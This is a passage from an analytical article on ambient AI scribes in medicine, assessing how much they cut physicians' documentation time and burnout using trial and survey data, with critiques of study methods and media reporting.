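| Documentation, hours per 8 scheduled | 2.68 → 2.57 | 2.55 → 2.66 | 16.0 minutes less (13.7 to 18.3 less) |
| Total EHR time, hours per 8 scheduled | 7.36 → 6.77 | 7.03 → 6.87 | 13.4 minutes less (9.1 to 17.7 less) |
| Work outside work, hours per 8 scheduled | 3.53 → 3.28 | 3.53 → 3.50 | 3.1 minutes less (6.8 less to 0.5 more) |
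| Visits per week | 28.2 → 26.8 | 26.3 → 24.5 | 0.49 more (0.17 to 0.81 more) |

The last column cannot be calculated exactly from the others. For the before-and-after figures, Rotenstein and colleagues started the "after" period when the first clinician in each organisation received a scribe, so it includes months when many adopters were still waiting for theirs. The model uses the date each clinician received a scribe. For total EHR time, subtracting one figure from the other gives 26 minutes, about twice the model's estimate.

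Documentation time fell by 10% and total EHR time by 3%. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that total EHR time may have fallen less because clinicians spent some of the saved minutes on messages, test results or reading charts. They did not measure this, and the two confidence intervals overlap.

After-hours time did not change significantly. The data are compatible with no change and with a saving of nearly seven minutes. The saving became significant when the researchers left out Mass General Brigham or UC Davis, and also when they used a different estimator. The study therefore does not establish that scribes have no effect on after-hours work, but it gives little reason to expect a large effect for the average adopter.

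Garewal correctly converts the rise in visits into "roughly one additional patient every two weeks", but that rise is relative to non-adopters. Adopters' weekly visits fell from 28.2 to 26.8, while non-adopters' visits fell slightly further. The researchers estimated the extra revenue at $167 a month per adopter.

The main weakness is that clinicians opted in at four of the five systems. The model controls for lasting differences between clinicians, but not for changes that coincide with getting a scribe. For example, a physician might ask for a scribe when taking on a busier clinic or resolving to finish notes on time. Difference-in-differences assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the scribe. The two groups mostly moved together in the months before access, which supports that assumption but cannot prove it.

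The comparison group also came mostly from one health system, with 74% of the non-adopters working at Mass General Brigham. The researchers repeated the analysis without that system and found that including it had, if anything, made their estimates more conservative.

### What 16 minutes means for one physician

The median physician in the AMA survey spent 35 hours a week on direct patient care. If all of those hours are scheduled visits, they contain 35 ÷ 8 = 4.375 blocks of eight hours, so the average saving for this physician would be:

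- 16.0 × 4.375 = 70 minutes less documentation a week
- 13.4 × 4.375 = 59 minutes less in the EHR altogether

At the adopters' starting rate, the same physician would have spent 11.7 hours a week on documentation, so about 10.5 would remain after the saving. Work outside scheduled hours would fall by 14 minutes a week, with a range from 30 minutes less to 2 minutes more. These estimates assume that the saving grows in proportion to clinic hours. Rotenstein and colleagues warn that the academic clinicians they studied had relatively few visits and may not resemble physicians with fuller schedules.

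News reports often omitted the period over which the time was saved. HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* gives the 16.0 minutes without any period, so a reader could take it as the saving per visit. Adopters could not have saved that much per visit, because they began with only about ten minutes of documentation for each, assuming half-hour appointments and therefore 16 visits in eight hours.

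Mass General Brigham's press release for the study, *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, describes the savings as "daily". HIT Consultant's April report, *JAMA Study* (Pennic, 2026), gives them "per 8-hour shift". The two match only on a day with eight hours of booked patients. A physician who books 16 hours a week and spends the rest on research or teaching would save 32 minutes a week, or about six minutes a day. NEJM Clinician avoids this mismatch by reporting about two fewer minutes in the EHR per hour of clinical care.

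Akula's opinion column, which HIT Consultant published on 6 August, relies on the same *JAMA* study as Garewal, so it is not independent support for Garewal's figures. Akula warns that leaders who treat a scribe as an ordinary software purchase will get the "16-minute-a-day version", and expects organisations that train staff and redesign their workflows to do better. Akula may be right, but the study cannot confirm it, because the researchers averaged over five rollouts and did not compare ways of introducing a scribe.

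The 16 minutes saved works out to about 60 seconds per visit with half-hour appointments, or 40 seconds with 20-minute ones. That is two to three times the 22 seconds at Permanente, even though the 16 minutes also covers visits where adopters left the scribe off. Garewal therefore has the order backwards, because the five academic systems saved more time per visit than Permanente did.

One likely reason is that Permanente physicians spent less time on documentation to begin with. The pilot group started at 5.3 minutes a visit, compared with roughly seven to ten minutes for the academic adopters. As a share of starting time, the savings are closer, at about 7% for Permanente and 10% for the academic systems.

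Garewal argues that small savings "still compound across a large ambulatory footprint". The total does grow with the number of visits, but it is spread across many physicians. Saving 22 seconds after each of 20 visits would let a doctor leave about seven minutes earlier, and a health system cannot combine those minutes into an extra full-time physician.

### Who saved most

Rotenstein told TechTarget that the results for particular groups matter more to health system leaders than the overall average. The table gives the estimated change for each group in minutes per 8 scheduled patient hours.

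| Group | Adopters | Documentation | Total EHR time | Work outside work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 509 | −26.9 | −25.0 | −3.4 |
| Medical specialties | 1,080 | −12.5 | −9.9 | −2.6 |
| Surgical specialties | 220 | −7.0 | −2.8 | −5.1 |
| Attending physicians (fully trained) and fellows | 1,574 | −13.3 | −8.2 | +0.2 |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 198 | −27.6 | −39.3 | −19.7 |
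| Residents | 37 | −94.4 | −113.9 | −89.9 |
| Women | 1,047 | −19.9 | −19.0 | −6.2 |
| Men | 762 | −10.8 | −5.9 | +0.8 |
| Used the scribe at half of visits or more | 577 | −27.3 | −21.3 | −5.5 |
| Used it less, or use unknown | 1,232 | −9.8 | −9.1 | −1.9 |

The AMA surveyed physicians, so the row for attending physicians best matches its respondents. Attending physicians saved 13.3 minutes of documentation, less than the headline 16.0, and their after-hours work hardly changed. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and residents raise the overall average. The residents' large figure comes from only 37 people who saw about nine patients a week. They had so few scheduled hours that scaling their results to eight greatly magnifies a modest change.

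Some groups saved more time because they spent more time on documentation to begin with. Women started with 3.09 hours and saved 19.9 minutes, or 11%, while men started with 2.11 hours and saved 10.8 minutes, or 9%. Primary care saved more even as a share of its starting time, at 15% compared with 8% in medical specialties and 6% in surgical ones. Conversation makes up much of a primary care visit, which may give a scribe more material for the note.

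Adopters who used the scribe for at least half of their visits saved nearly three times as much documentation time as the rest. Rotenstein and colleagues identified 577 of 1,809 adopters (about 32%) as heavy users, but they lacked usage data for 452 adopters because some vendors could not supply it. Among the remaining 1,357, 43% were heavy users, so the true share is probably above 32%.

Occasional users might not save 27 minutes if they used the scribe more. Clinicians presumably keep using a scribe because it works for their patients and their way of writing, and a surgeon with five-minute follow-up visits may have good reason to leave it off. Still, time saved seems to rise with use. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review of studies, cites a finding that documentation time fell by about 30 seconds per scheduled hour for each additional 10%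 of visits with a scribe. Using a scribe in half of visits would then save about 20 minutes per eight scheduled hours, in the same range as the *JAMA* result.

### Emergency departments and other clinics

An emergency department is a harder setting for a scribe because physicians move between several patients and are constantly interrupted. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* covers 10,344 visits handled by 100 attending physicians at Stanford between February 2025 and March 2026. The physicians chose at each visit whether to use DAX Copilot, and they used it at 18.2% of visits.

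At those visits, physicians spent 72.6 seconds less on documentation during the shift and 9.1 seconds more after it, a net saving of about a minute. They may have left some drafts to check later. The median visit had no after-shift documentation with or without a scribe, so the extra time came from a minority of visits.

The researchers estimate that a physician who used the scribe for all 20 patients in an eight-hour shift would save about 24 minutes during the shift, or 21 after subtracting the extra time spent after it. But at the rate these physicians used the scribe, a physician would use it for fewer than four of the 20 patients and save between four and five minutes during the shift.

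Physicians could choose which visits to scribe, so they may have picked easier cases. Patients at scribed visits were younger and less seriously ill, and 30% of those visits were by video, compared with 10% of the others. Adjusting for these differences reduced the gap from 81 seconds to 72.6. The researchers also looked at tasks that a scribe should not affect, such as entering orders. If easier cases explained the gap, time on those tasks should have fallen too, but it mostly did not.

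Another of their checks is less convincing. The researchers randomly shuffled which of each physician's visits counted as scribed, 200 times, and the effect disappeared. This shows that the result is unlikely to be chance. The researchers take it as evidence against selection, but shuffling also breaks any link between scribe use and easy patients, so the effect would disappear even if selection had caused it.

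Frequent users of the scribe saved about as much time per scribed visit as less frequent users (71.6 and 64.2 seconds, a difference that chance could explain). This suggests that frequent users in the *JAMA* study may have saved more time mainly because they recorded more visits. But at Permanente, frequent users also saved more time on each note.

Other clinics report savings of a similar size. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap* describes a study of 99 clinicians using DAX, whose documentation time fell by 46 seconds per patient compared with matched colleagues, but whose after-hours time increased significantly. In another study, which had no comparison group, 332 physicians using Abridge spent 57 seconds less per note than before. Harvey et al. (2026) report that 79 clinicians who completed a pilot in Hawaii spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes, a fall of 21%. That is very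 close to 70 minutes a week, or 14 minutes a day over five days.

Savings are far larger in simulations. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that primary care clinicians in staged visits spent 69% less time on documentation with a scribe. In a simulation, every visit has a scribe, nobody interrupts, and the clinician has no established templates to use. The 69% may be a fair estimate of what the software can do in ideal conditions, but no large study of logged time in real clinics has found savings close to that.

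Even the logged savings may be too high. Harrop (2026), writing for the Medical Group Management Association, describes an editorial in *NEJM AI* that reviewed two randomised trials and put the saving at about 7 to 22 minutes per clinician per day. According to the editorial, some estimates may be inflated because they come from EHR logs rather than from watching clinicians work. Epic's five-second cutoff, for example, can miss time spent reading a draft.

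Physicians' impressions of how much time they save can't replace measurements from the logs. Harrop also cites a study in which nearly all physicians with a scribe thought their documentation time had fallen. The measured savings were modest and were mostly among those who had spent the most time on notes before using one.

### Savings over time

A short pilot may end before clinicians have got used to a scribe. Harrop describes a study of 220 primary care clinicians at a large Midwestern health system, covering more than 314,000 visits. Their documentation time was about 7% lower on the first day with the scribe and 15% lower by day 150. For a primary care clinician who starts with three hours of documentation per 8 scheduled patient hours, as in the *JAMA* study, that would save 13 minutes at first and 27 later.

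The later figure is almost the same as the 26.9 minutes for primary care in the *JAMA* study. The match is partly coincidence, since the *JAMA* estimate averages early and late months and includes people who barely used the tool. Still, the two studies found roughly similar savings in primary care.

After-hours work can rise before it falls. I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025) reports that after-hours work among primary care clinicians in Massachusetts was up 32% at day 10 and down 42% by day 50. They used a hybrid service in which AI drafted the notes and a remote human scribe also worked on them, so the figures may not apply to software alone. If the pattern does apply, a study covering only the first few weeks could find an increase in after-hours work and miss the later decrease.

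It is less clear what clinicians learn. At the Swedish provider Capio, Sanmark and colleagues found that editing a draft took as long after two months as before. This could fit with the Midwestern study if clinicians start using the scribe at more visits, or speaking in a way that produces better drafts, without getting faster at corrections.

A working paper by Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, fits that explanation. The three followed 1,868 physicians at an academic health network that introduced Abridge, and found that time spent writing notes fell further after the first three months. Over the first year, the average physician's use of the scribe increased from about 20 notes a month to nearly 80, and physicians became more likely to keep the draft. They also saw five or six more patients a month, compared with about two in the *JAMA* study.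 Rotenstein and colleagues' estimates are most reliable for the first five months after access, so they may miss part of any later gain.

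## What scribes do to burnout

The AMA survey measured what physicians expect AI to do about burnout, not what it has done so far. It asked in which ways, if any, they thought AI could affect physicians' wellbeing and burnout, and let them select all that applied. Of the 1,262 who answered, 73% selected a lighter administrative workload through automation, and 70% selected offloading or replacing some clinical tasks. Because the question was about what AI "could" do, physicians could select both even if they had never used a scribe, or had tried one and given it up.

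In another question, 1,603 physicians rated whether AI would help or harm various aspects of their work. Only 13% expected it to make stress and burnout worse. The share who expected it to help with cognitive overload (having more to keep in mind than one can manage) rose from 48% in 2024 to 64% in 2026. If the samples were random, that 16-point rise would have a margin of error of about four points. Both figures are for cognitive overload, although readers of the AMA's chart could easily take them to be about burnout. *Physicians' greatest use for AI?* (Henry, 2025) gives 48% for cognitive overload in 2024 and 54% for stress and burnout, which matches the AMA's own report for that year.

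The AMA measures burnout in a separate survey it runs in health systems. Berg reports that 42.9% of physicians in that survey felt a great deal of job stress in 2025, down from 50.7% in 2023, and that burnout also fell over those years. AI use was rising at the time, but neither survey report compares burnout between physicians who use AI and those who don't. Two randomised trials have made that comparison for scribes.

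### The UCLA trial

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to DAX Copilot, Nabla or their usual way of writing notes. The assignment balanced the three groups on starting note-writing time, burnout score and number of clinic days. The trial ran from 4 November 2024 to 3 January 2025 and covered about 72,000 visits.

All the physicians were volunteers. The researchers recruited them through referrals from leaders and emails to whole departments, according to an earlier version of the paper, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*. But they randomly assigned which volunteers got a scribe, so physicians who were keen on AI should have been spread fairly evenly across the groups.

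The table gives the difference between each scribe group and the usual-care group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Scale | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per note | Percentage change | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Mini-Z 2.0 total | 10 to 50, higher is better | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |
| Task load | 0 to 400, lower is better | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
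| Work exhaustion | 0 to 4, lower is better | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

The main outcome was time per note. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that it fell by 41 seconds among Nabla users, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. It also fell by 18 seconds in the usual-care group, from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds, perhaps because participants knew they were being timed. The reduction attributable to Nabla was therefore 23 seconds a note, just over half the raw fall and almost the same as the 22 seconds a visit at Permanente.

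Physicians used Nabla at only 29.5% of visits and DAX at 33.5%. If Nabla's average saving of 23 seconds per visit came entirely from the visits where physicians used it, they would have saved about 78 seconds at each of those visits (23 ÷ 0.295), close to the 73 seconds in Stanford's emergency department.

UCLA Health reports that burnout improved by about 7% in both scribe groups. This appears to be the change in the total Mini-Z score, since 2.8 points is 7% of the scale's 40-point range. It does not mean that 7% fewer physicians were burned out. The total also covers stress and the work environment, and the trial's abstract does not give the share of physicians who met a cutoff for burnout. Task load improved by 8% to 10% of its range, and exhaustion by 6% to 8%.

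For Nabla, the intervals for task load and exhaustion just include zero, probably because each group was small rather than because Nabla helped less than DAX. When the researchers combined the two scribe groups, task load fell by 35.8 points (7.9 to 63.7) and exhaustion by 0.27 (0.07 to 0.48), and neither interval includes zero.

The DAX group felt better without clearly saving time. Their estimated saving was 1.7%, or four or five seconds a note. Nabla users spent 7.8% less time per note than DAX users (0.1% to 15.5%), but their wellbeing scores improved by about the same amount. If saving time were what relieved burnout, Nabla users should have improved more. These results strongly suggest that it wasn't, but don't prove it, because the trial was too small to rule out a modest advantage for Nabla and the DAX interval allows for a saving of up to 9.4%.

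The wellbeing results also depend on what physicians wrote in a survey when they knew which group they were in. A physician who volunteered in the hope of getting a scribe, and was then told to carry on as usual, may have answered a little more gloomily, which would make the scribes look better. The researchers themselves call the improvements "potential" and want larger trials at several centres to confirm them. (UCLA Health calls this the first randomised trial to evaluate scribes rigorously. *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging* (2025) had already randomised clinicians, but with only 25 using DAX and 20 not, and its focus was efficiency.)

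### The UW Health trial

UW Health, the health system of the University of Wisconsin, tested Abridge's scribe on 66 physicians and other practitioners between August 2024 and March 2025. Every participant eventually got the scribe, but chance decided when. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes three waves of 22 people, who started six weeks apart over a 24-week schedule:

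| | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–12 | Weeks 13–18 | Weeks 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | Usual notes | Scribe | Scribe | Scribe |
| Wave 2 | Usual notes | Usual notes | Scribe | Scribe |
| Wave 3 | Usual notes | Usual notes | Usual notes | Scribe |

This is a stepped-wedge design. In weeks 7 to 18, the researchers could compare people who had a scribe with people who didn't, and each person's answers with their own earlier ones. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* explains that UW Health could not practically start everyone at once. The design also makes disappointment less of a problem than at UCLA, because those still waiting knew they would get a scribe later.

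The trial had two main outcomes, both from the Stanford Professional Fulfillment Index. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points (0.25 to 0.62) on a five-point scale, or 11% of the scale's range. *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* (Xi, 2026) describes the same score as a sum of ten items, ranging from 10 to 50. On that scale, the fall would be about 4.4 points.

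Professional fulfilment, the other main outcome, rose by only 0.14 points (0.004 to 0.28). Xi calls this non-significant even though the interval excludes zero and the p-value is 0.04, probably because researchers with two main outcomes usually set a stricter threshold than 0.05 for each, since testing two outcomes makes a false positive more likely. Either way, the gain is less than 4% of the range. The scribe seems to have made work less draining but not much more rewarding.

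Participants spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes (10 to 33), although they used the scribe for only 38% of the 71,487 notes in the trial. Work outside work fell by 30 minutes a day (5 to 54), but that result depended heavily on a small number of very long days. It was no longer significant when the researchers removed the top 3% of daily observations. UW Health's press release says the scribe cut documentation time by 30 minutes a day, which matches the after-hours figure rather than the 22 minutes for notes.

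*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that the university's hospitals and the National Institutes of Health funded the trial, and that the hospitals bought their licences. Abridge did not fund it. Random timing makes it unlikely that a general trend caused the improvement, but the 66 participants knew when they had the scribe, and the main outcomes were their own reports of how they felt. The results are therefore open to dispute, although Joel Gordon, UW Health's chief medical information officer, said that a trial like this "provides indisputable data".

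### Two scribes compared at Duke

A third randomised trial, at Duke University, had no usual-care group. In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 outpatient clinicians use two scribes, half starting with each product, and analysed surveys from 136 of them. Scores for personal and work-related burnout on the Copenhagen Burnout Index questionnaire fell with both products.

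Everyone in the trial had a scribe, so randomising the order in which clinicians used the two products can only show whether one was better than the other. The fall in burnout was measured against the clinicians' own answers before the trial. Dr. Jayne (2026), in *Curbside Consult with Dr. Jayne 3/23/26*, a column for the health IT site HIStalk, points out that Duke took the first 160 people to return the opening survey, which favours those who like new technology. The team also asked clinicians who rarely used the scribe whether they wanted more training or preferred to withdraw. If dissatisfied clinicians withdrew, the remaining answers would look better.

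Comparing the products is still useful because the results repeat the pattern at UCLA. One product saved 3.2 minutes a day more than the other (1.5 to 4.9), and clinicians were more satisfied with it, but burnout scores did not differ meaningfully. After-hours work was largely unaffected.

### Before-and-after studies

The most widely quoted drops in burnout come from studies that surveyed clinicians before and after they got a scribe, with no control group. Olson and colleagues did this at six health systems that used Abridge. *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* (You, Dbouk and colleagues, 2025) did the same at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts and Emory Healthcare in Georgia. The Hawaiian pilot in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found a smaller drop that could be due to chance.

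| Study | Questionnaire | Clinicians analysed | Burned out before | Burned out after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | One question (Mini-Z) | 186 | 51.9% | 38.8% at 30 days |
| You and colleagues, Mass General Brigham | Stanford index | 265 | 50.6% | 29.4% at 42 days |
| You and colleagues, Mass General Brigham | Stanford index | 192 | 52.6% | 30.7% at 84 days |
| *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* | One question, five answers | 79 | 59.5% | 50.6% after a three-month pilot |

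The burnout result in Olson and colleagues' study comes from 186 clinicians, not the 263 usually cited, because one of the six systems left the burnout question out of its survey. Burnout fell by 13.1 percentage points (6.5 to 19.7). At the stricter cutoff, it fell from 18.4% to 12.2%.

The share of clinicians with burnout fell by about a quarter, from 51.9% to 38.8%, but the same paper reports "74% lower odds" of burnout, which sounds far more dramatic. The odds are the share who are burned out divided by the share who are not. They fell 41%, from 0.519 ÷ 0.481 = 1.08 to 0.388 ÷ 0.612 = 0.63. The 74% comes from a statistical model that estimates the change in odds for an individual clinician, and such models give larger figures than the group's percentages do when clinicians differ a lot from one another.

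Drop-out is a serious problem in both of the larger studies. Olson and colleagues enrolled 451 people, of whom 60% completed both surveys. Mass General Brigham enrolled 873 clinicians, but only 30% answered both the first survey and the one at 42 days, and by 84 days the share had fallen to 22%. At Emory, You and colleagues could match before-and-after answers for only 62 of 557 clinicians. Of those 62, the number who felt that their way of documenting was good for their wellbeing rose from one to 20.

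Clinicians who had given up on the scribe had little reason to fill in a long survey about it. If the 70% at Mass General Brigham who did not answer started with the same burnout rate and did not change, the fall in burnout across everyone who enrolled would be 21.2 × 0.304, or 6.4 points instead of 21.2. The non-respondents may have done better or worse than that, but the overall result depends heavily on them.

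Volunteers cause a different problem. *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* used 100 hand-picked clinicians at Sutter Health, including clinical leaders and "medical informatics champions". Such people are likely to be good with new software and to want it to succeed. Other clinicians may sign up because they are having an unusually bad few months. Some of them would feel better a month later without any help, and without a control group, their recovery looks like an effect of the scribe.

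The national decline in burnout explains very little of these results. The steepest recent drop in the AMA's data was five points, from 2023 to 2024. That is about 0.4 points in 30 days, compared with the 13.1-point drop that Olson and colleagues found over the same length of time.

The survey method may matter more. Abridge itself sent the surveys at five of the six systems, the answers were not anonymous, and the second set of questions began with the words "With Abridge". A clinician who wanted to keep the scribe after the trial could see which answers would help. The two researchers who analysed the data had no contact with participants and took no money from Abridge, but their independence can't correct for how people answered.

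The Hawaiian pilot avoided one of these weaknesses, since all 79 clinicians who finished it completed both surveys. Burnout fell from 47 of them to 40. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 24 points to a rise of about 7, if one treats the two surveys as separate samples, as the researchers' test did. It therefore includes the 13-point fall in the six-system study. (A test that matched each person's two answers would probably have given a narrower range.)

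The average answers in the two studies are even closer. In Hawaii, the average fell from 2.8 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. Olson and colleagues converted their similar question to a ten-point scale, and the average fell by 0.47 points, or roughly 0.2 on the original five-point scale. The studies therefore found about the same change, and one result was statistically significant mainly because that study was larger.

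### What the meta-analysis adds

In *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) reviewed 21 studies of medical AI and pooled those on scribes. Across three studies, work exhaustion fell by an average of 0.35 points (0.12 to 0.58). Across another three, the odds of burnout fell to 0.47 times their previous level after clinicians got a scribe (0.25 to 0.86).

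Both confidence intervals exclude the possibility of no effect, but they concern the average effect across studies. Gong and colleagues also calculated prediction intervals, which estimate the range of true effects in new settings, such as a hospital that is considering buying a scribe. For exhaustion, the prediction interval runs from a fall of 1.03 points to a rise of 0.33. For burnout, it runs from an odds ratio of 0.06 to 3.82. Both prediction intervals include the possibility of no effect and of harm.

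The arithmetic suggests that the prediction interval for exhaustion is so wide because there were only three studies, rather than because scribes work in some places and fail in others. The confidence interval extends 0.23 points either side of the average. With three studies, statisticians get that distance by multiplying the standard error by 4.30, so the standard error is about 0.053. For a prediction interval from three studies, the multiplier is 12.7, which gives 0.68, the same distance the published interval extends. Differences between the studies therefore added nothing to its width, and a few more good trials could narrow it quickly.

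More before-and-after studies would not help in the same way. All three burnout studies in the pool compared clinicians with their own earlier answers, so the pooled average has the same weaknesses as the individual studies. Gong and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low for burnout and moderate for mental workload, and noted that the participants were early adopters who had volunteered. Their search ended in January 2026, before the Duke and Hawaiian results came out.

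### Why burnout falls more than the minutes suggest

The time savings are small. In the *JAMA* study, which included Mass General Brigham and Emory, access to a scribe cut documentation time by 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours and barely changed after-hours work. Yet in the surveys at Mass General Brigham, the number of burned-out clinicians fell by two-fifths.

Part of the mismatch comes from the cutoff. Anyone who moves from "I am beginning to burn out" to the next milder answer leaves the burned-out group, even if they feel only slightly better. When many people are close to the cutoff, a small average change moves a lot of them across it. The average score in Olson and colleagues' study fell by about 5% of its scale. The improvements in the randomised trials were no smaller, at 6% to 11% of their scales, although the questionnaires differ too much for a close comparison. A small average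 improvement in mood is not so hard to reconcile with a small time saving. The DAX group at UCLA is still hard to explain, because its physicians felt better without a clear time saving.

A scribe could help by letting clinicians concentrate on the patient instead of typing while they listen, think and talk. Olson and colleagues asked clinicians whether they could give patients their undivided attention, and the average answer rose from 6.5 to 8.6 out of ten. In Hawaii it rose from 3.5 to 4.1 out of five. Physicians interviewed for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* said they made more eye contact because they no longer had to keep looking at the screen. A visit may therefore be less tiring even if it takes just as long.

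Patients in Hawaii did not clearly notice the difference. For clinicians who used the scribe often, the share of patients who said their clinician had definitely listened carefully went from 92.6% to 93.2%, which could easily be chance. The scores were already so high that they had little room to improve. Clinicians may also have been listening well all along but found it hard work.

A related explanation is that scribes leave physicians less to remember. A physician who writes notes in the evening has to remember the details of every visit until then, and may worry about forgetting some. With a scribe, a draft is already written. In Hawaii, the average rating for the mental demand of writing notes fell from 12.3 to 6.6 out of 20, and the rating for feeling rushed fell from 14.6 to 6.1. Physicians in *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* were also positive about mental demand and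 time pressure, even though they disliked the length of the drafts and the editing they required.

That editing is a reason for caution. Gong and colleagues call the effort of checking "verification burden", and none of the studies in their review measured it with a validated questionnaire. The randomised evidence still suggests that total workload falls. But task load at UCLA improved by only about 9% of the scale for the two scribes combined, compared with 28% for mental demand in Hawaii. The Hawaiian question covered only writing notes, where scribes should help most. The rest of the difference may come from the Hawaiian study's lack of a control group, or from the UCLA physicians using their scribes at less than a third of visits.

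### Perceived and logged time

Physicians may also feel better because they overestimate how much time they save. Adler-Milstein and colleagues tested this in *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026). They surveyed 252 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, who had chosen to use Ambience's scribe, and compared their answers with their EHR logs for 12 weeks before and 12 weeks after a short settling-in period.

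Of those physicians, 32.5% said that the scribe decreased their documentation time significantly, and another 54% said somewhat. Logged documentation time also fell on average, from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour, but there was no control group, so the whole decrease can't be attributed to the scribe. The researchers did not find a reliable link between the decreases physicians reported and the changes in their logged time.

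A physician whose logged time had not changed still had an estimated 31% chance of reporting a significant decrease. The chance was only 43% for a physician who saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour, a huge amount. The difference is in the expected direction, and a larger study might confirm a weak link. Nearly everyone reported some saving, which also left little variation to compare with the logs. Still, a health system that relied on physicians' impressions to identify who was saving time would often pick the wrong people.

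The Hawaiian pilot found an even wider gap between the time clinicians reported and the time logged. Before the pilot, 25 of the 79 clinicians said they spent eight or more hours a week in the EHR outside clinic, and afterwards only six did. The number who reported three hours or less rose from 36 to 62. If we assign 9, 5.5 and 1.5 hours to the survey's top, middle and bottom bands, the average fell by roughly two hours a week. But the logs showed "pajama time" falling by just 3.6 minutes a day, or 18 minutes over five days, and that drop could be due to chance.

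Some of this gap comes from how the time was measured. The logged figures cover only the 45 clinicians who used the scribe most, and pajama time excludes weekday work finished before 5:30 pm. But differences in definition seem unlikely to explain the gap between 18 minutes and two hours.

Adler-Milstein and colleagues suggest that less mental effort could feel like less time. If so, the exaggerated savings are a sign of the relief that scribes give clinicians during and after visits, not a separate cause of it. Clinicians might also overestimate the savings because they were promised a time saver, although one clinician in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* found DAX "far less time-saving than I had anticipated".

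### How much is enthusiasm

Any survey about a new tool may measure excitement along with the tool's effects. Most physicians in the AMA survey expected AI to reduce administrative work, and people who expect relief tend to report it. None of the three randomised trials could rule this out, because physicians know when they are using a scribe. Most trial participants also used one for only a few weeks or months.

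The improvements were selective, which counts against enthusiasm as the whole explanation. A physician in a generally good mood about work should report more fulfilment as well as less exhaustion. At UW Health, fulfilment hardly changed. At Mass General Brigham, it rose from 34.0% to 37.4% of respondents after 42 days, while burnout fell by 21 points. The share who intended to leave rose from 24.9% to 27.2%. Neither increase was statistically significant. Fulfilment may respond more slowly than exhaustion, but this is roughly the pattern one would expect from a tool that removes a tiresome chore and leaves the rest of the job unchanged.

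Burnout at Mass General Brigham had also fallen by about as much at 84 days as at 42, but this evidence is weaker because people stopped answering the survey in between.

Scribes probably make work modestly less exhausting, on average, for clinicians who volunteer to use them. Reduced mental effort explains the results at UCLA and Duke better than time savings do. It is unknown how much of the improvement is due to the volunteers' enthusiasm.

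### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A longer trial with a control group would be the simplest way to test whether enthusiasm for a new tool explains the fall in burnout. If so, the difference in burnout between the two groups should close over a year. Researchers could also give the control group something new, such as training and better note templates, with the same amount of attention from the trial team. If burnout fell equally in both groups, that would suggest the scribe itself added little.

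A trial could test whether scribes reduce burnout by easing demands on attention and memory or by reducing writing. One group would get only a searchable transcript of each visit, and another would get the full draft note. Physicians with a transcript would not need to type during the visit or remember what the patient said, but they would still have to write the note. If their burnout fell as much as it did in the group with drafts, the relief would come mostly from what happens during the visit. Short surveys at the end of each clinic session, matched with that day's logs, would show whether physicians feel better only on days when they save time or on every day they use the scribe.

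Another option is to switch the scribe off for a month for randomly chosen physicians. The Duke trial had no such break between its two products. Someone other than the vendor should send the surveys, and the questions should not name the product. Researchers could also track outcomes that depend less on mood, such as resignations, sick leave and reductions in working hours.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose that 45% of physicians are burned out under usual care and that a scribe lowers this to 38%, about half the fall that Olson and colleagues found. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group would need about:

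(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.38 × 0.62) ÷ 0.07² = 773 physicians

That is nearly ten times the size of each group at UCLA. Using each physician's earlier answers would reduce the number, as would comparing average scores instead of the share above a cutoff. Several health systems together could enroll enough physicians. UW Health alone now has about 800 clinicians using its scribe, though it can no longer compare them with colleagues who are waiting for one.

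The researchers would also need to hold the number of visits steady. In the San Francisco study, the health system did not ask physicians to do more work in return for the scribe. Some physicians interviewed for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* feared that other employers would ask for more.

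## Where the saved time goes: visits, billing and pay

A physician who spends an hour less on records each week can go home earlier, do other work in the EHR or see another patient. A scribe can also increase what a practice bills for its existing visits, even if it saves no time, because a fuller note can justify a higher charge. Insurers object to this increase.

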